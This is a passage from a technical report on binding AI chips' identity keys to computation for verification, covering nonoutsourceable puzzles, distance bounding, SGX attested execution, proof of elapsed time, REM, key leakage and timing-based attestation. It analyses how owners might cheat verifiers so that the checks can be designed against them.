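The cryptocurrency Ergo used a puzzle of this type. Chepurnoy, Kharin and Meshkov (2019), in *Autolykos*, describe a search in which the miner keeps a list of 2²⁶ numbers, about 2 gigabytes, in memory. For each nonce, the miner adds up 32 numbers from the list to get *f*, and then computes

*d* = *f* · *x* − *sk* mod *q*

Here *sk* is the miner's private key, *x* is a one-time secret and *q* is a fixed prime. A nonce solves the puzzle if *d* is small enough. Every attempt uses the private key, so an operator who wanted others to do the search would have to trust them with that key. The published solution contains only public keys, the nonce and *d*.

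Ergo removed the requirement at block 417,792. Version 2 of Autolykos needs no private key and therefore allows pools, according to Ergo Platform's mining instructions. Ergo Platform's *Autolykos* page says that after more than a year of experience, the developers concluded that nonoutsourceable mining was unattractive to small miners. The reason was probably the long wait for a reward, since Ergo Platform's *Ergo SmartPools and Decentralized Mining* (2021) says that solo miners need pools because finding a block alone takes too long. With a new block every two minutes, a miner with a hundred-thousandth of the network's computing power would wait 139 days on average.

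The other stated reason was that pools could form anyway using smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Chepurnoy presented one way to do this in 2020, in *Bypassing Non-Outsourceable Proof-of-Work Schemes Using Collateralized Smart Contracts*. A miner who joins a pool deposits collateral worth at least the reward. If the miner collects any block reward, the contract lets the pool take the collateral, so the miner gains nothing by stealing the reward. The method defeats the earlier schemes except the strongly nonoutsourceable ones, provided the contract can read the puzzle's solution.

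The threat of theft deters outsourcing only while the two parties distrust each other, and at Ergo a deposit was enough to make up for the lack of trust.

### Distance bounding and terrorist fraud

A similar deterrent appears in distance-bounding protocols. In a survey of these protocols, Rasmussen, Singelée and colleagues mention contactless payment and access control as important uses. One threat is terrorist fraud, which *Symbolic analysis of terrorist fraud resistance* defines as a distant, dishonest prover helping an accomplice to pass one check without giving the accomplice any advantage in later ones. As in a split prover, the key is in one place and the device that answers the verifier is in another.

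Bussard and Bagga's *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* (2005) combined the timed exchange with a proof that the prover knows a private key. Protocols of this kind typically turn the private key into two strings of bits. Each string alone looks random, but anyone with both can calculate the key. In each fast round, the verifier unpredictably chooses one of the two strings, asks for one bit from it, and times the reply.

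The distant prover is too far away to answer in time, so the accomplice needs both strings in advance, and having both is enough to work out the key. With only one string, the accomplice on average knows the answer in half the rounds and guesses correctly in half of the rest. The chance of passing is 3/4 per round, or about one in 10,000 for all 32 rounds.

*A Terrorist-fraud Resistant and Extractor-free Anonymous Distance-bounding Protocol* points out that such designs assume provers want to protect their long-term credentials even from accomplices. Its own protocols do not expose the long-term key, but they let the accomplice impersonate the prover later by replaying whatever the prover handed over, which should also discourage a rational prover.

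### What remains when the owner cannot read the key

These deterrents work on someone who knows a key and would lose something by sharing it. The owner of an AI chip cannot read the chip's identity key, and so cannot reveal it by helping a second device. Devices A and B also belong to the same owner, who has no reason to fear theft between them.

Making the key more valuable would not change this. If a government tied an operating licence to each key, the owner would still risk nothing by letting device A sign for device B, because each signature fits only one step of one challenge. Device B learns nothing that it could use later. (The exception is a scheme like Permacoin's, in which signatures reveal the key, and that would harm the verifier more than the owner.)

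*Formal Analysis of Distance Bounding with Secure Hardware* (Kilinç and Vaudenay, 2018) studies protocols that involve protected hardware, so its setting is closer to that of an AI chip. If the hardware never releases its key, the owner can only move the whole device or relay messages to it, and relaying takes time.

The verifier can rely only on the delay at each step and on rules that the root of trust enforces on the use of the key. One rule is to sign each numbered step of a challenge only once, so that the owner cannot try several inputs and keep the most convenient result. Another is to sign challenge steps with a separate key, certified by the identity key. The chip signs a very large number of values supplied by the owner's software, and if it used the identity key for these, the owner could submit a value that would also serve as a false attestation report. The most effective rule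 would be to accept inputs only from the chip's own arithmetic units. This would prevent the owner from signing on the chip while computing elsewhere, without any need for timing, but it requires trusted hardware around the computation as well as around the key.

### Public-key signatures and MACs

A chain can use a message authentication code (MAC) at each step instead of a signature. The table compares HMAC, a common MAC, with three signature schemes. Ed25519 is a fast modern scheme, and ML-DSA-44 is meant to resist quantum computers. The times are rough figures for one server processor core. The last column shows how much a 3-microsecond round trip would slow a split prover if each step contained only the key operation.

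| Scheme | Size | Time to produce | Size of a million | Added by a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256 | 32 bytes | 0.5 microseconds | 32 MB | 600% |
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 30 microseconds | 64 MB | 10% |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 100 microseconds | 2.4 GB | 3% |
| RSA-2048 | 256 bytes | 500 microseconds | 256 MB | 0.6% |

MACs are better for detecting a split between neighbouring machines. Even Ed25519 allows only about 33,000 steps per second, which is the rate needed for such a split to cause a 10% slowdown, and this leaves the accelerator no time to work between signatures. The processor in a root of trust is usually much slower than a server core, so the real margins would be smaller. All four schemes are fast enough to detect a split between countries, because a 30-millisecond round trip would make even the RSA chain about sixty times slower.

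A court or a second regulator can check signatures without gaining the power to forge them, whereas a verifier who checks MACs could use the shared secret to impersonate the chip. Thieves who copied a regulator's database of MAC keys could impersonate every chip in it.

A verifier with the MAC key can recompute every tag, though, so the prover needs to send only the final value. With signatures, the prover has to send them all, because the verifier can check signatures but not produce them. The prover could send only a sample of the steps, but this would leave the verifier less certain.

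The two can be combined. The root of trust could draw a fresh random MAC key for each challenge, keep it secret until the chain ends, and keep a running hash of every input it received. It would then use the identity key to sign the verifier's nonce, the MAC key and the hash, and publish all three with the signature. Anyone could then recompute the chain, but nobody outside the root of trust would have had the MAC key in time to run it elsewhere.

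Without the running hash, the owner could feed the root of trust meaningless inputs to get the MAC key quickly, then let device B run the real chain alone. The root of trust must never reuse a MAC key, or the owner could learn the key in a practice run.

### Why each step needs exactly one valid signature

Many signature schemes use a new random number for each signature, so one message can have a huge number of valid signatures. This is harmless when a signature only certifies a finished result. In a chain, however, each valid signature leads to a different next input, so a prover who can choose the signature can influence the later steps of the computation.

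Suppose the signature selects the next memory address, and device A has room for only a tenth of the memory. If A can produce any number of different signatures for the same step, it needs ten on average to find one that selects an address in its tenth. The whole walk then stays inside a memory small enough to sit next to the key, and the accelerator is no longer needed. A has to do ten times as much signing, so it will miss the deadline if signing takes up most of each step. If G takes up most of each step, the extra signatures may take less time than the verifier normally allows for timing errors.

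Autolykos shows how effective this kind of search can be. Chepurnoy and colleagues explain that *d* is part of a Schnorr signature, a standard type that uses a random number, and that solving the puzzle means trying nonces and keys until a valid signature has an unusually small *d*. This search is the intended work in a lottery, but in a challenge chain the same freedom would let the prover choose which path the computation takes.

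The nonoutsourceable version of Permacoin in Miller's thesis lets the miner choose which strings to reveal only in the last signature, which claims the reward. Inside the loop, a hash determines exactly which strings the miner must reveal. For the last signature, the miner can reveal any *q*′ of 4*q*′ strings. If *q*′ were 10, there would be almost 850 million ways to do this, but the choice is harmless because no later step depends on it.

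Deterministic signing removes the problem if the root of trust works as designed. Ed25519, for example, calculates its internal random number from the key and the message, so the same message always gets the same signature. But the verifier cannot tell from a signature whether the signer followed that rule. If a flaw let the owner influence the random number, the root of trust could produce other signatures that pass every check.

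A unique signature scheme gives a stronger guarantee, because each message has only one valid signature under a given public key, and even someone who has the private key can't produce another. RSA signatures with a fixed, full-length hash have this property. So do BLS signatures, which are 48 bytes long in their shortest common form but slower to produce than Ed25519 signatures. An HMAC tag is also unique for a given message and key.

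Some schemes let even someone without the key choose between valid signatures. An ECDSA signature, another common type, is a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*), and if that pair is valid, so is (*r*, *n* − *s*), where *n* is a public constant. Device B could therefore turn every signature it receives into a second valid one without asking device A. If B held half the memory, it could keep 75% of its reads within that half instead of 50%. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only the smaller of the two possible values of *s*.

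## Run the challenge inside trusted hardware

A verifier can rule out a split prover without timing anything if the key signs only results that a known program has computed inside protected hardware. The owner can still send the device any input, but cannot get it to sign an answer computed elsewhere. Certified execution on a controlled PUF works this way, and some commercial processors offer a similar service through enclaves. If the protection holds, the machine's owner cannot read or alter an enclave's code or data.

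### Attested execution

Intel's enclave technology is called Software Guard Extensions (SGX). A challenge that uses it could run as follows.

1. The verifier publishes the challenge program and calculates its measurement, a hash of the enclave's contents at the start.
2. The owner loads the program into an enclave, and the processor calculates the measurement for itself.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random value *r*. The program runs the task and obtains the result *y*.
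4. The program gives *r* and *y* to the processor, which signs them together with the measurement, using a key protected by the hardware.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the measurement and *r*.

In compute-then-sign, the root of trust signs any result that the owner supplies. Here, device B can compute *y*, but the owner cannot get it signed. A program altered to accept *y* from outside would have a different measurement, so the verifier would reject it. This holds even if device B is right beside device A, so the test needs no dependent chain and no estimate of the owner's network delays.

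A deadline is still useful for measuring speed. Without one, the signature shows only that the chip did the work after it received *r*, not whether the work took a second or a day. But the verifier only has to compare the time with the chip's normal speed, and a generous allowance for timing errors does not let a split prover pass.

The program inside the enclave has to do the heavy computation itself. Enclaves exchange data with ordinary software on the same machine, so a program that sent its matrix multiplications to an unprotected accelerator would sign results it had not computed. If the challenge is meant to test an AI chip, the protected area has to include the chip's arithmetic units, as it does in confidential computing on GPUs.

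| | Timed chain of keyed steps | Attested execution |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle to a split | A round trip at every step | The key signs only the program's own results |
| What the verifier must know | The chip's speed and the shortest likely round trip | The program's measurement |
| What must resist the owner | The part that holds the key | That part and everything that runs the program |

Attested execution therefore replaces assumptions about delay with assumptions about hardware and its manufacturer. In *REM*, a design for cryptocurrency mining inside SGX enclaves, Zhang, Eyal and colleagues (2017) assume that Intel gives signing keys only to genuine processors and does not wrongly revoke those keys. They argue that if Intel cheated, it would lose more through damage to its reputation than it could gain from mining.

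The verifier also has to trust the program, because the processor will sign the program's output even if the program is faulty. LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Sawtooth Blockchain Security (Part One)* (2018) advises keeping enclave code as small as possible, and gives a programming-language interpreter as an example of code that does not belong there.

### Proof of elapsed time

Intel's proof of elapsed time uses attested execution among parties who do not trust each other. It replaces Bitcoin's energy-intensive mining with a random wait. Each computer in the network, called a node, waits for a time chosen inside its enclave, and the node with the shortest wait adds the next block of transactions. *Multi-Certificate Attacks Against Proof-of-Elapsed-Time And Their Countermeasures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the blockchain software Hyperledger Sawtooth implements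 it.

1. **Enrolment.** The node starts the enclave program, which generates a key pair. The node broadcasts the public key with an attestation, and the other nodes check the attestation and record the key. They can tell when two attestations come from the same processor, so a second enrolment replaces the first.
2. **Drawing the wait.** The enclave computes a MAC over the node's address and the identifier of the last winning certificate, with a key derived from the processor's own secret. It converts the MAC into a number *u* between 0 and 1, which determines the wait.
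3. **Waiting.** The enclave tells the node how long to wait and stops running. When the time is up, the node calls it again.
4. **Certificate.** The enclave reads a trusted clock to confirm that the time has passed. It also checks a counter that can only go up, which is meant to limit the node to one certificate per wait. It then signs a certificate with the node's private key.
5. **Election.** The nodes broadcast their certificates, and the shortest wait wins.

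The wait follows an exponential distribution with a fixed minimum:

wait = *w* + *m* ln(1/*u*)

Here *w* is the minimum wait, and *m* is a target time multiplied by the estimated number of nodes. In one example, Wang and colleagues use a minimum of 1 second and a target of 20 seconds. With 100 nodes, *m* is 2,000 seconds. A node that draws *u* = 0.5 waits 1,387 seconds, and one that draws 0.99 waits 21 seconds. The average wait is 33 minutes, but the shortest of 100 waits averages 21 seconds. In a larger network each node waits longer, but blocks still arrive at about the same rate.

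A certificate proves that a genuine processor's clock advanced by the required time. It is not evidence of computing power, because an old laptop can wait as well as a new server. The scheme binds the key to the program, but the program does almost no computation. The enclave does not run during the wait, so the processor is free for other work.

Wang and colleagues also found that nodes could cheat without breaking into the enclave. In Sawtooth 1.0.5, a node could supply any address in step 2, so it could try addresses until one gave a short wait. A prover gains the same kind of freedom when a step has many valid signatures. A node could also delay the clock reading in step 4 and start more enclaves before the counter changed. It then had many certificates for one wait and could publish the one that gave it the best chance in the next round. Version 1.1 fixed both flaws.

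Another weakness remained because the enclave reveals the length of the wait before it begins. A node with a very short wait can repeat it several times before the round closes, and again choose among the certificates. Wang and colleagues estimate that in a network of 100 nodes, this raises the node's chance of winning the next round from 1% to 29%. Their formula overestimates this chance because it treats making at least two certificates, at least three and so on as separate cases, when they overlap. Counting each case once gives about 5%. Wang and colleagues propose a version that keeps the length of the wait secret until it has passed.

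### The test for nodes that win too often

Someone who breaks into an enclave or extracts its key can issue certificates without waiting. Sawtooth limits the damage with a statistical test on how often each node wins. If the chain has *M* blocks and an honest node wins each with probability *p*, a node with *W* wins gets the score

*z* = (*W* − *Mp*) / √(*Mp*(1 − *p*))

The other nodes reject its new block if *z* exceeds a cut-off. *On Security Analysis of Proof-of-Elapsed-Time (PoET)* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2017) lists candidate cut-offs ranging from 1.645 to 3.075.

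Suppose a network has 100 nodes and 10,000 blocks. An honest node wins 100 blocks on average, with a standard deviation of 9.95. A node with 120 wins has a score of 2.01, which fails the strictest cut-off but passes the others. The strictest cut-off also rejects an honest node about 5% of the time in a single test, compared with 0.1% for the most lenient.

The next table shows how much a compromised node can gain under the most lenient cut-off. The last column gives the number of compromised nodes, out of 100, that could together produce more than half the blocks.

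| Blocks in the chain | Fair share per node | Most a node can win | Nodes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 130 | 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,305 | 49 |

The test is weak on a short record because honest nodes' luck varies so much, but on a long record a compromised node can gain only a few per cent.

Chen and colleagues asked how many nodes an attacker would need if the test were perfect, so that it caught every node whose waits did not follow the prescribed distribution. Their attacker fully controls the compromised nodes and makes each one imitate the luckiest honest node. No test can then reject the compromised nodes without also rejecting an honest one. They proved that for a large network of *n* nodes, the attacker needs only a fraction of the nodes proportional to

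log log *n* / log *n*

In Bitcoin, by contrast, an attacker needs about half the computing power, however large the network is. Chen and colleagues' fraction shrinks slowly as *n* grows, although they describe it as very small when *n* is relatively large. With natural logarithms, the expression is 0.28 for 1,000 nodes and 0.19 for a million, before multiplying by a constant that the proof does not give.

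A direct calculation shows that the danger depends on the length of the attack. Over a period in which the average node wins one block, the luckiest of 1,000 nodes will probably win five or six. If every compromised node claims five, the attacker can outpace the honest nodes with just over a sixth of the network. But over a period in which the average node wins 100 blocks, the luckiest wins only about 132, and the attacker needs 43% of the network. The low threshold therefore applies to short bursts like the one in the proof, where the attacker only has to make up a fixed number of blocks.

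Chen and colleagues suggest two remedies. The designers could make the waits more uniform, so an attacker would gain less by imitating lucky nodes. If all waits were equal, the attacker would need more than half the nodes, but many nodes would finish at once and produce conflicting blocks. Alternatively, the test could reject blocks from a share of the fastest nodes, even if some are honest.

Hyperledger archived Sawtooth on 1 February 2024 at the maintainers' request. LF Decentralized Trust's *Blockchain Pioneers* says that development continues in another open-source community, Splinter. According to that community's *Sawtooth PoET* page, the current version of PoET does not use trusted hardware and tolerates nodes that crash but not nodes that cheat. The page describes a version with SGX as still in development.

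Proof of Luck, which Milutinovic and colleagues proposed in 2016, chooses the winner by a random number instead of a random wait. *Deconstructing Blockchains* (2019) explains that each node's enclave draws a number and the network compares the numbers. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes the enclave's role as supplying unbiased randomness. Winning does not show that a chip is powerful either.

### REM

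In REM, miners run useful programs supplied by customers, such as protein-folding calculations, inside SGX enclaves. REM measures this work by the number of instructions the processor executes, and each instruction has the same tiny chance *d* of winning a block.

Drawing a random number after every instruction would be far too slow. The enclave instead runs a piece of work that lasts about 10 seconds, counts its *n* instructions and draws once, with a chance of winning of

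1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

Suppose a processor executes 3 billion instructions per second and *d* is one in 10 trillion. A 10-second piece of work contains 30 billion instructions and has a 0.3% chance of winning, so the processor wins about once an hour. A processor that executes twice as many instructions wins about twice as often.

#### Counting instructions honestly

Zhang and colleagues would have preferred to count processor cycles, which measure effort more accurately. But the miner controls the operating system, which can change the processor's cycle counters. The counters also keep running while an enclave is paused, so a miner could run several enclaves and count the same cycles more than once.

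REM therefore adds the counting to the program itself. Its tools divide the program into stretches of code without branches. At the start of each stretch, they insert an instruction that adds the number of instructions in the stretch to a reserved register. If the addition came at the end, a program written to cheat could jump into the middle of a stretch and be credited with instructions it had skipped.

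The customer or miner who supplies the program may want to inflate the count, so REM imposes further rules:

- The program cannot rewrite its own code while it runs.
- Only one thread can run, because a second thread could alter the count while the first was paused.
- The program can start only through a small trusted wrapper, which reads the count and draws the random number.
- Jumps can land only at approved places in the code.

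The prototype did not enforce the rule about jumps. Zhang and colleagues say existing tools could enforce it with a known overhead, but their measurements do not include that overhead.

#### Checking programs that nobody has seen before

The other miners need to know that a winning program followed these rules. They can't keep a list of approved measurements, because anyone may write a new program. Storing every program on the blockchain would take too much space, and an organisation that approved programs could approve one that always won.

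REM solves this with a second enclave program, the compliance checker, whose measurement is the only one built into the blockchain software. The checker disassembles a program, confirms that it counts correctly, and signs a statement that includes the program's measurement. A winning block then carries two attestations, one showing that the approved checker accepted the program and the other showing that the program won.

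The same processor has to sign both. Otherwise, an attacker who had broken one processor could use it to approve dishonest programs and run them on any number of intact processors.

A verifier who sends a fixed challenge program knows the program's measurement in advance, and so needs neither the counting nor the checker. Both would be useful if a verifier wanted to accept an owner's ordinary work as evidence of computing power, without interrupting it for a test. But a quick instruction adds as much to the count as a slow one, so an owner could raise the count by choosing programs with many quick instructions.

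#### Measured overhead

Zhang and colleagues ran four programs on an Intel 6700K desktop processor, and compared REM with ordinary execution outside an enclave.

| Program | Added running time |
|---|---|
| zlib data compression | 5.8% |
| Protein folding | 6.5% |
| SHA-3 hashing | 10.8% |
| Training a classifier (a support vector machine) | 14.4% |

Counting added the most overhead to hashing because its code branches often, and each branch requires another addition. The classifier finished quickly, so the fixed overhead of entering the enclave had a larger effect. For the other three programs, the enclave itself added less than 1%. These overheads are modest, but the tests ran ordinary instructions on a single processor, without an accelerator.

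#### Broken and outdated chips

In the basic version of proof of elapsed time, an attacker who breaks one chip can win every round. Zhang and colleagues assume that some attackers will extract a chip's attestation key and then lie about its random numbers and work. But these attackers can't invent new chips, because only Intel can issue valid keys and all signatures made with one key can be linked.

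REM limits each chip to the number of blocks the fastest honest processor could plausibly win. If that processor wins an average of one block an hour, its total after *t* hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean *t*. The network rejects a chip's new block if the chip's total is above a chosen percentile of that distribution.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 60 days of mining 1,000 times, with the limit at the 60th percentile. A broken chip at first won about 27% more than the fastest honest one, but its advantage fell below 10% within 55 blocks. Their analysis gives a long-run advantage of 0.6%. The rule also rejects some honest blocks, about 0.6% in the long run.

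This rule works well for a lottery, where the network can tolerate a few cheats who each collect one good chip's winnings. It would not help a verifier who wants to know whether a particular AI chip is working, because the owner of a broken chip would claim the normal output of one good chip, which is the most the rule allows.

REM also removes the incentive to hoard old chips. Under proof of elapsed time, every processor has the same chance of winning, so miners do best by filling racks with cheap, outdated processors that do nothing else. REM rewards miners for the instructions their processors run, which favours newer processors that also earn money from useful work. Zhang and colleagues compared several designs in an economic model and found that REM wasted the least.

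They also considered paying each processor according to its potential speed, but an SGX enclave had no secure way to tell which processor model it was running on. A verifier of AI chips would have the same problem if the attestation did not identify the chip model. The verifier could instead get the model from the manufacturer's certificate or measure the chip's speed with a timed task.

### When attestation keys leak

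When Zhang and colleagues published REM in 2017, they knew of no practical attack that extracted an attestation key, but thought they should prepare for one. In 2025, academic researchers reported recovering attestation keys from current server processors, using attacks that required physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD responded that their protections are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

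That answer is little use to a regulator who suspects the chip's owner, though it may satisfy a company that rents servers from a cloud provider it trusts. If the enclave is the scheme's only protection, the regulator must rely on hardware that its makers do not promise will withstand attacks by the owner, who is the most likely attacker.

An owner with a copied attestation key can sign a statement that any program ran in a genuine enclave and gave any result, without running the program. A better program therefore does not help. If the verifier accepts a signature from any genuine processor, the owner can use one copied key to answer challenges for a whole fleet. A register that links each key to one chip limits the damage to the chips whose keys have leaked.

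The manufacturer can revoke a leaked key, but only after somebody notices the leak. A limit like REM's would expose a key that signed more work than one chip can do, but not an owner who used each copied key to claim only one chip's work.

Copying the key defeats both attested execution and a timed chain of keyed steps. Attested execution also fails if an owner can alter a computation inside the enclave without learning the key, because the processor signs the false result. A timed chain still works in that case, since device B has to consult the key at every step. A verifier could combine the two by running a keyed chain inside the enclave under a deadline, with the chain's key held in a separate root of trust. An owner who broke only the enclave would still need a round trip to that key at every step.

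The two approaches also differ in how much computing an owner can avoid with a copied key. A verifier that relies on attestation may be tempted to accept a result without checking it, since the enclave is supposed to guarantee that the result is correct. An owner with a copied key could then return invented results without doing any computing. If the verifier checks the answer and enforces a deadline, the owner still needs hardware about as fast as the claimed chip.

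## Check keyed answers and set the pass mark

A verifier can check an unkeyed checksum by recomputing it, because every chip of the same model returns the same number. To recompute a keyed answer, the verifier would need the chip's secret, and each extra copy of that secret could be stolen. Several methods avoid this problem, and they differ in whom the verifier must trust and how much damage a leak would do.

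### Ways to check a keyed answer

The manufacturer can record each chip's key before sale and give the verifier a copy. The verifier then recomputes the whole chain and compares the final values. The manufacturer can limit the damage from a stolen key database by keeping the permanent keys offline. If the root of trust derives each day's key from the permanent key and the date, the verifier needs only the current day's keys, and a leak from the verifier exposes only that day's keys.

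The root of trust and the verifier agree on a **fresh session key** for each challenge by exchanging public values, as SAGE does after its checksum. The root of trust signs its value with the identity key. The verifier can then recompute the chain without holding a permanent secret, so a leak affects only one challenge. The root of trust must keep the session key from the owner until the test ends. Because the verifier could have computed the same answer itself, it cannot prove the result to anyone else unless the root of trust later publishes the key with a signature.

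The manufacturer can run the full challenge on each chip before sale and record the final answers for many random seeds. This works for any keyed function with exact outputs, and the key never leaves the chip. If each challenge takes half a second, recording 1,000 answers takes about eight minutes per chip. At 32 bytes per answer, the records for 10,000 chips take up 320 megabytes. The verifier must use each seed only once. An owner who gets the unused answers can pass without the chip or any computing until the seeds run out. The verifier can instead use a model of a PUF, as *PUFatt* does, but a leaked model is worse than leaked answers because it can be used to answer every future challenge.

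Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting functions, so that an owner who has learned to imitate one still has to worry about others. The manufacturer would have to record answers for all of them before selling the chip.

If the chip signs every step in the transcript, the verifier holds only the public key, so a leak from the verifier doesn't help an owner cheat. The drawbacks are that signing is slow and the transcript is large.

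| Method | Who could forge an answer | Cost of a leak from the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Key shared at manufacture | Manufacturer and verifier | Every chip in the database, permanently |
| Fresh session key | Verifier, for that challenge | One challenge |
| Stored answers | Anyone with the list | All unused challenges |
| Signed transcript | Nobody without the identity key | None |

The verifier still has to trust the manufacturer to certify only genuine chips and to keep no extra copies of their keys. Alpay and Alpay similarly note that NVIDIA's attestation requires trust in the vendor's key hierarchy.

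Recomputing a full chain can also be slow. An AMD server needed 21.6 seconds to check SAGE's reference checksum. At that rate, one server would take 60 hours to check 10,000 chips once.

### Checking a random sample

With a signed transcript, the verifier can check a few steps instead of all of them. The prover first has to commit to the whole transcript, so it cannot prepare only the steps it expects the verifier to choose.

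1. The prover puts every step's input and signature into a Merkle tree and sends the root of the tree before the deadline.
2. The verifier then picks steps at random.
3. The prover sends the input and signature for each chosen step and for the step after it, with the hashes that connect them to the root.
4. The verifier checks the signatures, repeats the heavy computation G for each chosen step, and confirms that the result is the next step's input.

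For a million steps with 64-byte signatures, 500 checks need less than a megabyte of data, compared with 64 megabytes for all the signatures. If G is a matrix multiplication, the verifier may be able to check random linear combinations of the result's rows and columns, as Monfared and colleagues suggest, instead of repeating the full multiplication. For two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, a standard check of this kind takes about 400 million operations instead of 1.1 trillion, but the prover has to send the whole result.

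If a fraction *w* of the steps is wrong, the chance that *m* random checks miss them all is

(1 − *w*)^*m*

When 1% of steps are wrong, 500 checks miss them all with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. When only 0.1% are wrong, the chance rises to 61%, and the verifier needs about 5,000 checks to bring it back to 0.7%.

Sampling is therefore good at catching an owner who skips much of the work, but in a dependent chain the owner can cheat with a single wrong step. Suppose the owner invents a value for the midpoint of a million-step chain and works on both halves at once. Device B can compute on one half while it waits for a reply on the other, so the round trips add no delay if each is shorter than a step. Only the step leading to the invented value is wrong, and 500 random checks have a 0.05% chance of finding it.

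The root of trust can prevent this by numbering the steps and signing them only in order. The owner then cannot work on the second half before finishing the first. The only way to skip the wait for a reply is to submit an invented input before the reply arrives, which leaves one false link each time. Skipping 1% of the waits would save the owner only 1% of the delay and make 1% of the links false, which 500 checks would almost certainly detect.

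An ordinary split prover makes every call to the genuine key, waits for every reply and computes every step correctly, so even a check of the entire transcript finds no errors. Sampling makes sure that the owner has done the work and made the calls in order, but only timing can show that the key and the computation were far apart.

### Timing across a network

The verifier can measure time with its own clock, but the result includes delays in the network and in the software at both ends. Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues, in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, tested how well this works in an ordinary office. They ran a checksum similar to Pioneer's on 31 identical Dell desktops with Windows XP. A server timed them from ten network links away, through six switches and three routers. The checksum's 2.5 million iterations took about 110 milliseconds.

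The simulated attacker altered the checksum code and forged the correct answer. This took only 1.7% longer on average, or about 1.9 milliseconds, but the server could still distinguish forged answers from honest ones. For 30 of the 31 computers, the upper limit for honest times (three standard deviations above the average) was between 111.3 and 111.5 milliseconds. The other computer's times varied more, and its limit was 112.4 milliseconds.

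Software caused some of the noise. An early version used Windows functions to pause the computer's other processor cores during the test. This added unpredictable delays of up to 16 milliseconds, far longer than the attack itself, so Kovah and colleagues removed that step.

In further tests, forwarding the challenge to an identical desktop nearby added about 1.6 milliseconds. But when a slower laptop forwarded its challenge to the desktop, the response time fell from 128.3 to 111.3 milliseconds, so a verifier that checked only for late answers would have accepted the forwarded answer.

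A verifier on the public internet has to allow for longer and more variable delays, which the owner may exploit. Monfared and colleagues' rule subtracts a fixed amount for latency from each measured time. If the verifier subtracts 10 milliseconds and the real delay is 1 millisecond, the owner gains 9 extra milliseconds in every round.

### A timer beside the device

A trusted timer next to the device can measure much smaller differences. *VIPER* (Li, McCune and Perrig, 2011) used a computer's main processor to check the firmware of a network card. Malware on the card could forward the challenge through its network port to a faster helper.

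VIPER replaces one long checksum with many short exchanges. Li and colleagues assumed that the helper needs no time to compute, so the test works only if the card can compute its answer in less time than a message takes to reach the helper and return. The computing time in each step of a keyed chain must meet the same requirement.

One test used a Netgear card with two 200-megahertz processors. Sending a challenge and reading back a reply took 1,375 nanoseconds without any computing and 2,202 with the checksum, so the checksum took 827. Sending the smallest possible message over the card's gigabit Ethernet port and receiving the smallest possible reply takes 1,152 nanoseconds, even with a zero-length cable and no processing at either end. Having a helper compute the checksum would replace the 827 nanoseconds with at least 1,152, adding at least 325 to the exchange. The standard deviation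 of honest exchanges was 4 nanoseconds, so that delay would be easy to detect.

Another feature makes forwarding slower. The card keeps 26 checksum values, and the next challenge determines which one it must return. The helper has no advance information about which value the processor will request, so it has to send back every value that might be needed. A key-binding test could use the same method to increase the traffic between devices A and B.

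Li and colleagues then built the attack by connecting two computers directly by cable and programming the second computer's card to return an answer immediately, without computing anything. One exchange took 43.72 microseconds, about 20 times as long as an honest one.

The final version of VIPER has a smaller margin than these figures suggest. To keep the card busy between challenges, Li and colleagues doubled the computing in each exchange. It then took longer than the theoretical minimum for a helper, so this version can detect the attack they built but might miss a perfect one. They considered this a minor limitation because they were mainly concerned with attackers several network hops away.

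VIPER's security depends on a trusted main processor and operating system, and on attackers being unable to physically change the hardware. The owner of an AI chip controls the processor and operating system and can change the hardware. A nearby timer would therefore have to be a tamper-resistant device supplied by the verifier, or an enclave like the one that times SAGE. Ivanov and colleagues put the delay between that enclave's processor and the GPU at about 500 nanoseconds.

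### A clock in trusted hardware

The timer can also be part of the hardware that holds the key. *Remote Attestation on Legacy Operating Systems With Trusted Platform Modules* (Schellekens, Wyseur and Preneel, 2008) proposes combining a timed checksum with the TPM's ability to sign timestamps. *Design and Analysis of Trusted Computing Platforms* (Schellekens, 2012) gives the protocol in detail.

1. The verifier sends a random value *n*.
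2. The TPM signs *n* together with its current clock reading *t*₁.
3. The computer uses this signed timestamp as the seed for the checksum.
4. The TPM signs the finished checksum together with a second clock reading, *t*₂.
5. The verifier checks both signatures and the checksum, and confirms that the TPM has not restarted between the two readings.

The verifier accepts the time if

*t*₂ − *t*₁ < checksum time + signing time + allowance

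Network delay between the verifier and the computer does not affect this difference. But a slow computer with a TPM can send the first timestamp to a faster computer and have its own TPM sign the answer that comes back. This setup, called a split prover, adds only one round trip.

Schellekens and colleagues did not fully implement the protocol, but they found problems with the TPMs' clocks in early experiments. The TPM specification allows a resolution as coarse as 1 millisecond, which is what an Infineon TPM provided. The counter in an Atmel TPM went up by one after each command instead of measuring time.

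Kovah and colleagues implemented the protocol on 32 of the Dell computers. It detected their altered checksum, but TPMs of the same model counted slightly different numbers of ticks for the same work, so each one needed its own baseline. The two signatures also raised the total time from about 0.1 seconds to 1.3 seconds. Forwarding the work to an identical computer raised the average count from 844.25 ticks to 844.87, too little to detect reliably.

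| Timer | Honest answer | With a helper | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server on the network (Kovah and colleagues) | 109.9 ms | 111.5 ms | 1.4% |
| Adjacent processor, attack as built (Li and colleagues) | 2.2 µs | 43.7 µs | 1,900% |
| Adjacent processor, fastest possible attack (Li and colleagues) | 2.2 µs | 2.5 µs | 15% |
| Clock in the TPM (Kovah and colleagues) | 844.25 ticks | 844.87 ticks | 0.07% |

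A coarse clock would be less of a problem for key binding because the delay adds up over many steps. A million round trips of 3 microseconds add 3 seconds, or 3,000 ticks of a 1-millisecond clock. The root of trust takes part in every step, so it could also record the time of the first and last calls without extra messages.

The owner must not be able to slow that clock. Schellekens notes that a TPM may get its timing from the data bus that connects it to the rest of the computer, which the owner can alter. If the clock ran at a seventh of its proper speed, 3.5 seconds would look like half a second. The root of trust therefore needs its own oscillator. The verifier can also compare the reported time with its own clock, which would reveal an error of several seconds even across a poor network connection.

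### Choosing the pass mark

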